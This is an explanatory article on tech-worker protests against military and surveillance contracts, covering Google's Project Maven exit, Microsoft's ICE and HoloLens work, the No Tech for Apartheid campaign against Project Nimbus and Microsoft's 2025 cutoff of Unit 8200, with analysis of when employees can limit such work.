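# No Tech for Apartheid and tech-worker protest against military and surveillance AI

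## What did the tech-worker protests of 2018 and 2019 win, and how long did it last?

No Tech for Apartheid is a campaign by Google and Amazon workers and allied groups to end Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion under which the two companies supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli state. ("Apartheid" is the campaigners' description of Israel's treatment of Palestinians. Israel rejects the term.) Employees at Google and Microsoft had also asked their companies to give up government customers on moral grounds in 2018 and 2019. People still measure later campaigns against the protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon program, because it ended with Google leaving the contract.

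The protests of 2018 and 2019 had mixed results. Google's workers pressured the company into leaving one military contract and adopting a written policy on weapons, which it has since dropped. A separate walkout changed their terms of employment. Microsoft's workers protested against a contract with immigration enforcement and another with the Army, but the company kept both.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have machine-learning software scan drone footage and flag what human analysts should look at. Google signed a contract for the work that September. The deal was part of a larger push by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

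Gizmodo, a technology news site, disclosed Google's part in March 2018, and the company at first played it down. A spokesman said that the technology "flags images for human review" and served only non-offensive uses, according to eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*. Executives added that the work would help save lives. Firstpost reported that the employees who objected worried about using a young technology in lethal situations. Much of the dispute was over how to judge software that does not fire weapons itself but flags vehicles for an analyst who may be looking for a target.

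In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter to Google's chief executive, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a Cambridge researcher's survey of such protests. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, as quoted in In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. They demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By early June the letter had more than 4,600 signatures, and at least 13 employees had resigned in protest, according to Firstpost.

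On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. This was less than the signers had asked for, since Google kept working under the contract until then. The link between the protest and the decision is unusually well documented. Android Authority (2018) noted that Greene reportedly told employees the backlash had been bad for the company, and Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. In October the company also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract.

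Google answered the second demand on June 7, when it published its AI Principles. They set out seven objectives, such as social benefit and safety, followed by a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose or use is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them
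- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms"
- anything built for an end that conflicts with widely accepted principles of human rights or international law

This was much narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology. In the same post, Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The wording may not have kept Google out of Maven, since the company maintained that flagging images was non-offensive. Google named no outside body to settle such questions, so its own managers would decide what counted as a weapon.

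In August 2018 news broke of Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored search engine for China, and employees started another open letter. In an email that Belfield quotes, two of them anonymously called the pattern of fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole." They thought individual employees organizing against each new project could not be the only safeguard.

### How the Maven result eroded

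Google was only one of the companies on Project Maven, and the Pentagon carried on with others, of which the data-analysis company Palantir became the best known. The employees had changed what Google sold, and those who signed the letter to keep their own work out of drone strikes could call that a success. But they had not stopped the military from using machine learning in this way, as some may have hoped to do.

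Google also moved closer to the military. In November 2021, Wired published "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon." Google signed Project Nimbus that year, while its list of excluded applications was still in force.

Google dropped the list itself on February 4, 2025. In a post called *Responsible AI*, the company announced that it was "updating" its Principles to focus on three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Its stated reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. Google wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should together build AI that, among other things, "supports national security."

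Google did not say in the post that it had removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance; reporters found out by comparing the old and new Principles. Senator Markey's office complained to the company that the closest it had come to mentioning the change was a "vague" line about pursuing AI responsibly. The new Principles, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), commit Google to "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. These commitments describe how Google will work but do not rule out any particular use.

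Google kept parts of the 2018 text, including commitments to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In the 2018 list of excluded applications, only the entry on technologies likely to cause overall harm allowed for such a weighing. The entries on weapons and surveillance made no exception for benefits. That list is now gone, so an engineer who objects to a project can no longer point to a line in a published policy, as in 2019, and has to persuade managers that they have misjudged the balance of benefits and risks.

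The pledge lasted about six years and eight months, which is fairly long for a corporate policy that no law or contract required. It may have kept Google away from work that outsiders never heard about, but Google was able to withdraw it with a blog post. In its latest responsibility report, Google (2026) describes the revised Principles as still guiding its work, and the company has since made a new agreement with the Pentagon.

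### The Google Walkout

The largest protest of the period was about sexual harassment and misconduct at Google, not military work. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day after news that the company had offered a large exit package to an executive accused of harassment. More than four times as many people took part as had signed the Maven petition, even though walking out takes more courage than signing a petition.

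According to Belfield, the walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff. Forced arbitration is a term in an employment contract that requires workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to sue. Critics object to it particularly in harassment cases because it keeps complaints out of public view. Contractors had also joined the walkout, but the concession did not cover them.

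Google could grant the demand to end forced arbitration much more easily than the demand to drop Maven. Ending forced arbitration meant changing the company's own paperwork, without losing customers or giving up a market, whereas dropping Maven undermined Greene's effort to win government business. Managers also had little disagreement among the staff to exploit, because employees who differ about the Pentagon can agree that harassment victims should be able to sue, and few executives would care to argue otherwise in public. American labor law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and a demand that the company refuse a customer has a weaker claim to that protection. A concession on arbitration also left managers in charge of what Google builds and for whom. So although the walkout is good evidence that Google's workforce could influence the company, it is rather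 poor evidence that it could do so on military contracts.

This gain has also lasted better, partly because it no longer depends on Google alone. A 2022 federal law, the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, lets workers take sexual harassment and assault cases to court even if their contracts require arbitration.

The people who organized the walkout fared worse. In April 2019 two of them, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, wrote that Google was demoting or reassigning them in retaliation, which Google denied. Colleagues held a sit-in, but both women had left the company by the end of July. Google introduced new rules on protest and political talk at work, and later in the year it cut back the weekly staff meetings where employees were used to questioning executives. In September, however, a settlement with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal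 agency that enforces labor law, required Google to state explicitly that employees could discuss workplace issues with each other and with the press.

In November 2019, Google fired four employees, including Rebecca Rivers, who had protested against the company's business with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had breached security by accessing and distributing information outside the scope of their jobs. Activists inside the company replied that employees there routinely read widely in internal documents, and that Google advertised this openness to recruits. In December 2020, the labor board's prosecutors issued a formal complaint, which alleged but did not establish that Google had interfered with protected organizing. Still, a Google employee considering a protest in 2020 had reason to expect a harsher response than the Maven signers had received two years earlier.

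### Microsoft and ICE

The first protest at Microsoft was about the company's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In January 2018, Microsoft said in a blog post that it was "proud" to support ICE with Azure, its cloud platform. The post resurfaced in June, while the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the border. More than 100 employees signed an open letter to chief executive Satya Nadella, according to *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018).

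Microsoft's contract with ICE was worth $19.4 million. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* printed the employees' letter in full. The signers wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract at once, adopt a public policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law, and commit to transparency and review of its government contracts. A few outsiders joined the protest, including a developer who cancelled his own contract with Microsoft and an artist who pulled out of a company event.

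Nadella replied the same day in a memo to all staff, published in Axios' *Under fire, Microsoft CEO calls child separation policy "abhorrent"* (2018). He called the separation policy "cruel and abusive" and said Microsoft was not working on any project related to it. He wrote that the work for ICE supported "legacy mail, calendar, messaging and document management workloads," and he gave no sign that it would end.

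This defense was awkward because Microsoft's own advertising had alarmed the employees. Jason Zander, the executive in charge of Azure, told them that the ICE work involved no AI or facial recognition, but the January post had promoted Azure as a way for the agency to speed up facial recognition. Both statements could be true, since the post described what Azure made possible, not what ICE was using. The issue returned in October 2019, when staff circulated a letter about a separate ICE contract at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary (Bergen and Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub’s ICE Contract*).

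Microsoft still serves ICE, and on a larger scale. In February 2026 The Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that the agency had more than tripled the data it stored on Azure in six months and appeared to be using AI-driven products to search and analyze it. Microsoft told Reuters that it provides "cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools" to ICE, that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and that it does not believe ICE is conducting any (Singh, 2026). If The Guardian's account is right, ICE now uses Microsoft's products for much more than the mail and calendars mentioned in Nadella's memo. The Real News Network reported that No Azure for Apartheid, the Microsoft workers' campaign against the company's contracts with the Israeli military, picketed the Redmond headquarters that same month and also renewed the 2018 demand to end the ICE contracts.

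### The HoloLens headsets

The second Microsoft protest was more like the Maven protest. In November 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft $479 million to turn HoloLens, a headset that laid virtual graphics over the wearer's view, into prototypes of a combat device called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Military buyers wanted "increased lethality, mobility and situational awareness," according to procurement documents cited by CNN Business (2019), and the contract could eventually lead to more than 100,000 headsets.

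Microsoft employees published their letter on February 22, 2019. *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (O'Brien, 2019) reported more than 50 signatures that day, and Task & Purpose's *'We do not want to become war profiteers'* reported the organizers' count of over 250 some days later. The signers accepted that Microsoft had long licensed technology to the military, but objected that the HoloLens contract crossed into weapons development for the first time. According to Silicon Republic, they asked the company to cancel the contract, stop developing "any and all weapons technology," and appoint an independent ethics board.

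Nadella rejected the petition within three days. "We're not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies," he told CNN Business, adding that the decision was not about "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people in a company." By that reasoning, the number of signatures did not matter because voters had already chosen who directs the armed forces. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had earlier offered to help employees who objected to a project move to another part of the business. His offer addressed the objections of employees who did not want to build weapons themselves, but not the signers' larger claim that the people who make a technology should have a say in its use.

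The headset program eventually collapsed for other reasons. The Army bought 5,000 units of one version in 2022 and 5,000 of the next in 2023, and soldiers who wore them reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025). The Pentagon's inspector general had warned in 2022 that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion, the projected cost of the full program, on equipment that soldiers would not want to use. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to hand the contract to Anduril, a defense technology company. The Army agreed in April and stopped all testing, production and fielding of IVAS that month, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office.

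There is no good evidence that the protest played any part in the handover. It came six years after the letter, Microsoft went on developing the headset throughout, and the soldiers' complaints and the auditors' warning are enough to explain the outcome. When it announced the transfer, Microsoft (2025) did not mention employee objections and called the headset "a product that soldiers love." The company also stayed in military work, since the same agreement made Azure Anduril's preferred cloud for IVAS and for its AI technologies in general.

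The Army still wants such a device. Anduril is building prototypes for a successor program and plans to deliver 170 of them in the next phase, and a production award could follow in fiscal 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026).

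## What has No Tech for Apartheid achieved against Project Nimbus?

No Tech for Apartheid has not ended Project Nimbus, and there is no public sign that it has limited how Israel uses the service. It has helped make an obscure procurement deal widely known, and opposition inside Google has lasted five years even though the company fired dozens of the people involved. The campaign had a harder task than the Maven protesters, who needed Google to let a contract run out, because Israel wrote the Nimbus contract so that the companies could not easily leave.

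### The contract

Google and Amazon won the Nimbus tender in April 2021, ahead of Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, and signed the contract in May. *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (Scheer, 2021) reports that they agreed to supply cloud services to Israel's public sector and military. A cloud customer rents storage, computing power and ready-made software, including machine-learning tools, from a provider's data centers. Both companies were building data centers in Israel and planned to serve the government from Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany until the Israeli ones were ready.

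Google presented the deal as civilian. Its announcement, *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021), mentioned healthcare, transportation and education and did not mention the armed forces. But the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) are partners in the project, according to the *Nimbus Tender* page of Israel's Government Procurement Administration.

The Nimbus contract has a first term of seven years, and Israel may extend it to as many as 23. Counting from the signing, the first term would end around May 2028 and the longest possible extension in 2044. Google employees noted in an internal report that the company would have "limited ability" to walk away, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). So Google may not be able to leave Nimbus the way it left Maven, by declining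 to renew.

Leaving early would be even harder. When reporters asked in May 2021 whether the companies could shut off their services, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at Israel's Finance Ministry, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." He added that they could not deny service to particular government bodies either, Data Center Dynamics reported. Officials had planned for service to continue even if the companies came under pressure to boycott Israel, according to Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*.

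Many more details of this no-shutdown clause came out in October 2025, in an investigation by The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It drew on leaked Finance Ministry documents that The Guardian had obtained, including a final version of the contract. According to +972's article, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that restricted it would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to the ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

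The same documents show that Israeli officials worried about the companies cutting off service because of employee or shareholder pressure. In 2022 The Intercept had speculated that Israel might be trying to avoid a repeat of Maven. Google and Amazon could still break the contract, but the campaign is asking them to lose a customer and pay undisclosed penalties. Microsoft, which had separate contracts with the Israeli military, was able to cut off some services to Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, in 2025.

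### What Google says about the work

Google's standard answer to critics is that Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified work, or at military workloads (computing jobs that a customer runs) that bear on weapons or intelligence. This wording describes the contract's purpose and does not rule out the military as a customer. Google also says that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. When Bloomberg asked chief executive Sundar Pichai about Nimbus, he said it was a request for proposals from Israel's Finance Ministry, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Amazon says that it does not discuss customers without their consent and cannot see their workloads.

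Journalists, rather than the campaign, uncovered most of the evidence against Google's account. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) described the first large find, a set of training slides and videos from a publicly accessible portal for Nimbus users. Jack Poulson, who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry and had quit Google in protest in 2018, found the portal's address in Israeli contracting documents and gave it to the reporters.

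The slides showed that Israel was getting Google Cloud's full range of AI tools, including software to detect faces, sort images, track objects and, supposedly, read emotions. They mentioned training for individual agencies and gave the Ministry of Defense as an example. But most were standard materials that Google shows to any cloud customer, and none detailed how Israel was using the tools.

Google limited its ready-made image tool to finding faces, without identifying whose they were. It also offered AutoML, which lets customers train models on their own data and download them to run offline. Google could not see what a downloaded model was doing, which matters for any promise about how its technology is used. One employee told The Intercept that the company had no technical means of monitoring cloud customers in any case.

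In February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate said that "phenomenal things are happening in battle because of the Nimbus public cloud," but would not go into details. The Israeli computing site People and Computers quoted the remark, and Wired later reported it in English. It is weak evidence about any particular use, because an official has reasons to talk up a government project. But he did say that Nimbus was helping in combat, which nobody would expect from Google's description of it.

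In an internal assessment written before Google won the contract, employees expected "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the software and warned that it could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank. The New York Times first published parts of the assessment in December 2024, and The Intercept reported more of it in May 2025. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military.

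The internal reports also suggest how Google might defend its statement. Nimbus was to cover unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, while a second contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about Natrolite. If the classified work runs under another contract, Google may be literally right that Nimbus is not directed at it, but a reader of the statement would be unlikely to guess that a second contract existed. The part about weapons is harder to defend, because The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) had already used an Israeli procurement document to link Nimbus to two state arms makers. One of them, Israel Aerospace Industries, makes munitions that Israel has used in Gaza.

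The October 2025 investigation also revealed a secret signal for alerting Israel to court orders for its data. Courts that order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data often forbid it to tell the customer. According to the leaked documents, the Nimbus contract requires a company under such an order to pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the country's dialing code, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. An American order would mean 1,000 shekels (code 1) and an Italian one 3,900 (code 39). If the company decides that even this payment would break the order, it must pay 100,000 shekels.

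Google said it was "false" to imply that the company was involved in illegal activity, and Amazon said that it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Neither would say whether it had ever sent such a payment. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. The signal shows how far Israel went to protect its data from foreign courts, but not that the military uses Nimbus. The officials who drafted it noted that it "might collide" with American law.

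It is still unclear how much the Israeli military depends on Nimbus. Israeli security sources told +972 that the army had made extensive use of data centers and other infrastructure set up under the contract. The Jerusalem Post, in its account of the leak, wrote that the IDF was far from moving its operations to Nimbus and still relied largely on Microsoft's servers. Both accounts could be true, since the army has a great deal of data. The digital rights group EFF, which has pressed both companies over the contract, conceded in April 2026 that conclusive public evidence of specific violations had not emerged for all the cloud companies, but argued that the known risks were reason enough to act.

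### How the campaign developed

Google employees objected to this kind of work before the campaign began. In May 2021, during an 11-day conflict in Gaza, more than 250 of them asked executives to end contracts with institutions that they said supported Israeli violations of Palestinian rights, including the IDF. In July, Boaz Maoz, who ran Google Cloud in Israel, answered for the company that it would fulfil the contract "even if there are Google employees that oppose working with Israel," according to *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (Orbach, 2021).

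That October, Google and Amazon workers published an anonymous letter in The Guardian condemning Nimbus. *Google, Amazon workers demand tech giants pull plug on Israel deal* (Pachter, 2021) reported that hundreds of employees had signed it. Two advocacy groups, the Muslim organization MPower Change and the anti-Zionist Jewish Voice for Peace, launched No Tech for Apartheid to support the workers, and more than 40 organizations backed their demand. The organizers modeled the campaign on "No Tech for ICE," the Latino group Mijente's campaign against technology companies' work for immigration enforcement. Google and Amazon could not fire the outside groups, an advantage the Maven petitioners lacked.

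Ariel Koren, a marketing manager for Google's educational products, was one of the few employees who opposed Nimbus under her own name. Google told her to move to São Paulo within 17 days or lose her job. She called this retaliation, but the National Labor Relations Board dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence. She resigned publicly in August 2022. Another 15 workers then spoke out in protest, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus are Sharing Stories and Organizing Action this Thursday* (2022). On September 8, dozens of tech workers joined a rally outside Google's New York headquarters (Field, *Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military*, 2022).

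No known protest inside Amazon has matched the scale of those at Google, which may be one reason its executives have had to say so little. Protesters disrupted one of Amazon's cloud conferences in 2022, and Alestin Sphere, a Palestinian software engineer at the company, said in a statement to Common Dreams, "I do not want my work to support apartheid and war crimes." The Jerusalem Post wrote that Amazon, like Google, had fired employees who spoke out against its Israeli contracts, but gave no names or numbers.

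The protests became more confrontational after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza. In December, hundreds of people demonstrated outside Google's San Francisco offices. In March 2024, a Google Cloud engineer interrupted an Israeli technology conference in New York, shouting "I refuse to build technology that empowers genocide." Israel denies committing genocide. Google fired the engineer. In April, TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* reported that two other workers said they had resigned over Nimbus within the past month. By then the campaign's group at Google had more than 200 members.

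On April 16, 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale, they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. The occupations lasted nearly 10 hours, Alba and Love (2024) reported, and others protested in Seattle. More than 100 people took part across the three cities, according to Michigan Public (2024). Police arrested nine protesters. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more over the following week, about 50 in all by the organizers' count.

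### The dispute over the firings

Google said it fired people for their conduct. Chris Rackow, its head of security, wrote to staff that the protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property" and physically impeded colleagues' work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024). No Tech for Apartheid replied that the 28 included people who had not directly taken part in the sit-ins. Google denied this and dismissed claims that contradicted its account as "just nonsense," according to Fortune (2024). The two sides may have meant different things by "taking part," since an employee could support a sit-in without staying for it. But the only evidence for the campaign's claim, and for the total of about 50, is the campaign's own statements.

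The fired workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board accusing Google of illegal retaliation. No ruling appears to be public. Their case is harder to win because they were protesting about a customer, which the law protects less clearly, and because employers have more freedom to punish people for occupying an office than for signing a petition, whatever the cause. Anyone Google fired who had not joined the occupation would have a stronger case on the second point.

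### Results so far

The campaign has failed to win its main demand. Google and Amazon still hold the contract, and Israel is scheduled to make the next decision on it in 2028. Common Dreams noted that Google was reportedly negotiating further business with the Israeli government in the weeks before the sit-ins.

The campaign has not visibly limited Israel's use of the service either. EFF wrote in April 2026 that neither Google nor Amazon had taken meaningful action since it first contacted them in late 2024. Google had repeatedly promised to answer its questions, while Amazon had ignored its letters. Managers could have privately refused a request, but the contract appears to forbid this and nobody has reported a case.

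People outside the companies know far more about Nimbus than they did in 2021, and the campaign deserves some of the credit. It gave reporters a continuing story and employees who were willing to talk. Google workers reviewed the 2022 training documents for The Intercept and explained how a military might use the tools. But no public evidence connects the campaign to the leaks. Poulson and The Intercept found the training documents, the Times and The Intercept obtained Google's internal reports, and The Guardian obtained the Israeli contract papers.

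The protests seem to have cost the companies little. Before bidding, Google estimated that its Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private businesses. A day of disruption, some bad press and the replacement of about 50 employees would cost far less than that. The workers who lost their jobs have lost much more, relative to what they had. Some shareholders have also objected to Nimbus, but in 2025 the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, recommended voting against their proposal for an independent audit of how customers use its products in conflict zones.

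A shortage of recruits could hurt Google and Amazon more. In June 2024, Wired reported that more than 1,100 people from over 120 universities, who described themselves as science and engineering students and young workers, had pledged not to take jobs or internships at either company until it left Nimbus. Unlike employees who protest, people the companies have not yet hired cannot be fired. However, someone who would not have received an offer gives up nothing by signing, and there is no public count of signers who turned one down.

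The campaign has done best at recruiting activists, although its reach among employees is modest compared with the 2018 protest against Project Maven. It has about 200 members at Google, while the Maven letter had more than 4,600 signatures. Joining a group that managers are watching takes more commitment than signing a petition, so the difference in real support is probably smaller than the difference in numbers. An open letter from the campaign had 93,000 supporters by April 2024, but most of them cannot have been Google or Amazon engineers.

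After the firings, the campaign said that "Google is terrified of us" and that the dismissals would help the movement grow. There is no support for either claim beyond the campaign's own word. Google fired 28 people in a day and kept the contract, which does not seem to show fear. The campaign also said that it had not heard from any executive in three years, which suggests that Google felt little need to negotiate.

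The campaign's own actions are harder to trace in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, and most of the news about Nimbus in 2025 and 2026 came from journalists and EFF. Nimbus remained an issue inside Google. In October 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google's AI lab DeepMind, had resigned over military contracts. She said she had felt "so hypocritical" working on beneficial uses of AI while nobody around her mentioned Nimbus, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

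## When can employees still limit a company's military work?

Employees are most likely to limit a company's military work when the company is free to grant their request without giving up much, and when someone can show what the military customer is doing with the product. Both conditions held at Microsoft in September 2025, when it cut off some services to Unit 8200. According to leaked terms of the Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon are not free to do the same. Most employees also have less leverage than they did in 2018, when companies badly needed people who could build AI.

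### Where the leverage came from

In a 2020 survey of AI activism, Belfield credited the activists' successes to their shared culture and bargaining power. AI researchers were then a fairly small group who attended the same conferences and broadly agreed that they were responsible for how others used their work, so they could organize quickly. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centers was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

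Bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree, and to withstand the harm to oneself. An AI engineer who resigned in 2018 was hard to replace and could easily find another well-paid job. To judge whether this would last, Belfield used five economic factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who had studied the relative power of employers and unions: what the company sells, how bargaining is structured, how the company produces its goods, the state of the economy, and how committed employees are to acting together. He thought all of them except the structure of bargaining favored AI workers, but conditions in 2026 are much less favorable.

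Online services need constant maintenance, so a company cannot wait out a staff dispute by selling from stock. Belfield also thought that Google was more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, because Google depends on ordinary people choosing its products. That is still true of Google as a whole, but its cloud business sells mainly to companies and governments. There is also no sign that many people have stopped using Google's search engine because of Nimbus.

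In 2020, Belfield had already identified weaknesses in employees' bargaining position. Few had a union, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could say even after leaving. Google has since fired dozens of people over the 2024 sit-ins, and Microsoft has also fired protesters, so the risk is clearer to employees considering joining a protest. A union drive at Google DeepMind could strengthen some researchers' bargaining position.

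The biggest change is that AI systems now do much of the programming at leading AI companies. In 2020 companies could not easily replace skilled staff or keep operating with only a few of them, though Belfield warned that this might change as the work moved from research to implementation. A cloud provider could now probably keep a military contract running with fewer people than in 2018. The researchers who direct the AI systems may have become harder to replace, since each is responsible for more of the output, but this helps a protest only if they join it.

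Estimates of the number of AI specialists in the late 2010s ran from about 22,000 to 300,000. Belfield expected the supply to grow but could not say whether demand would keep up. Companies still compete for the best researchers, but many other tech workers now have to worry about layoffs. Techdirt reports that Microsoft will eventually cut more than 3,000 people from its Xbox games division, about a fifth of the staff there. This is weak evidence about the market for AI skills, since game developers are not AI researchers. Still, the cuts give Microsoft's Azure engineers a reason to be more careful about risking their jobs.

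Commitment is the hardest of the five to measure. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) wrote that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years. That is an impression from other people's writing, not a count, but Belfield had anticipated how it might happen, since a much larger workforce that had not all come up through the same few conferences could be less cohesive.

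Belfield also described military AI as a game with three players (the government, company managers and employees) who all had to agree before companies took up weapons work. This was a reasonable reading of 2018, but it fits Nimbus badly, since Google and Amazon have kept that contract through five years of objections.

### How companies push back

Belfield looked mainly at what employees could do. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, also studied how organizations respond. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit," and added cases from two earlier academic studies and from the news. Of the 87 candidates, they kept only those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organization, and they stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new. Most of the final 43 cases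 had nothing to do with the military. They include disputes over a British exam-grading algorithm and an airline chatbot that misled a customer.

One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these by discussion. They sorted what organizations did under pressure into six responses:

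- denying responsibility, for example by blaming a customer
- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting who can challenge them, and where
- defending the system as the right choice
- keeping information secret
- making small concessions, or delaying larger ones

They also identified five factors that affected the outcome: how clearly people could trace a concrete harm to someone, whether the challengers had allies and publicity, what the organization would lose by giving in and whether it had an alternative, whether anyone could enforce a change, and how the challengers framed the problem. In their view, strength in one factor could not make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition, for instance, could not replace an enforceable rule.

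Pi and colleagues coded Maven as a case where Google abandoned the system and changed its policies within the year. They coded Nimbus as unresolved after more than five years, and Google's main response as restricting challenges, because the contract keeps Google from withdrawing. For the same reason, they called the employee protests "structurally ineffective." They also judged that the harms in the Nimbus case were more anticipated than demonstrated, which made it harder to hold anyone responsible. When a protest threatens an organization's core interests and the harm is still mostly a prediction, they suggest that protesters gather evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding withdrawal.

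The coding makes Maven look like a more complete victory than it was, since the Pentagon kept the program and Google has dropped its pledge on weapons. The study also cannot show how often protests succeed. The researchers chose well-documented cases and drew the five factors from the cases those factors are supposed to explain. Microsoft's dispute over Unit 8200 is not among the 43 cases, so it offers a modest independent check.

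### Microsoft and Unit 8200

No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end all its Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government, disclose its other ties to Israel, and protect employees who spoke up. It also petitioned the company to call for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. More than 1,000 employees signed the petition, according to No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, and a figure of 1,527 has also circulated.

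Microsoft first responded to concerns from employees and the public on May 15, 2025, saying that it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to help (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

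On August 6 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had used Azure to build a system for storing and replaying the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, according to the investigation as quoted by The Nation (2025). It was unclear whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to research bombing targets in Gaza, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025). Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

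On August 15 Microsoft opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling. Later that month, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its Redmond headquarters. Seven current and former employees then held a sit-in at Brad Smith's office, LeadDev reported. Microsoft called the police. Within days it fired two employees over the sit-in, according to TechCentral's *‘No Azure for Apartheid’ sparks tensions inside Microsoft*. LeadDev put the total fired over protests on company premises at four.

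On September 25, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

### Who deserves the credit?

Supporters of the protesters linked the decision to the protests. The Real News titled its interview with three fired workers *Microsoft cancels Israeli spy unit access after revolt*. Smith did not mention the protests in his account. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and he thanked The Guardian for information that the company could not have obtained itself.

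The order of events supports Smith on one point. The encampment and the sit-in can't have caused the second review, because Microsoft opened it before either began, nine days after The Guardian's article. Employees had already been complaining for months when Microsoft conducted the first review and cleared itself, and the difference by August was the evidence.

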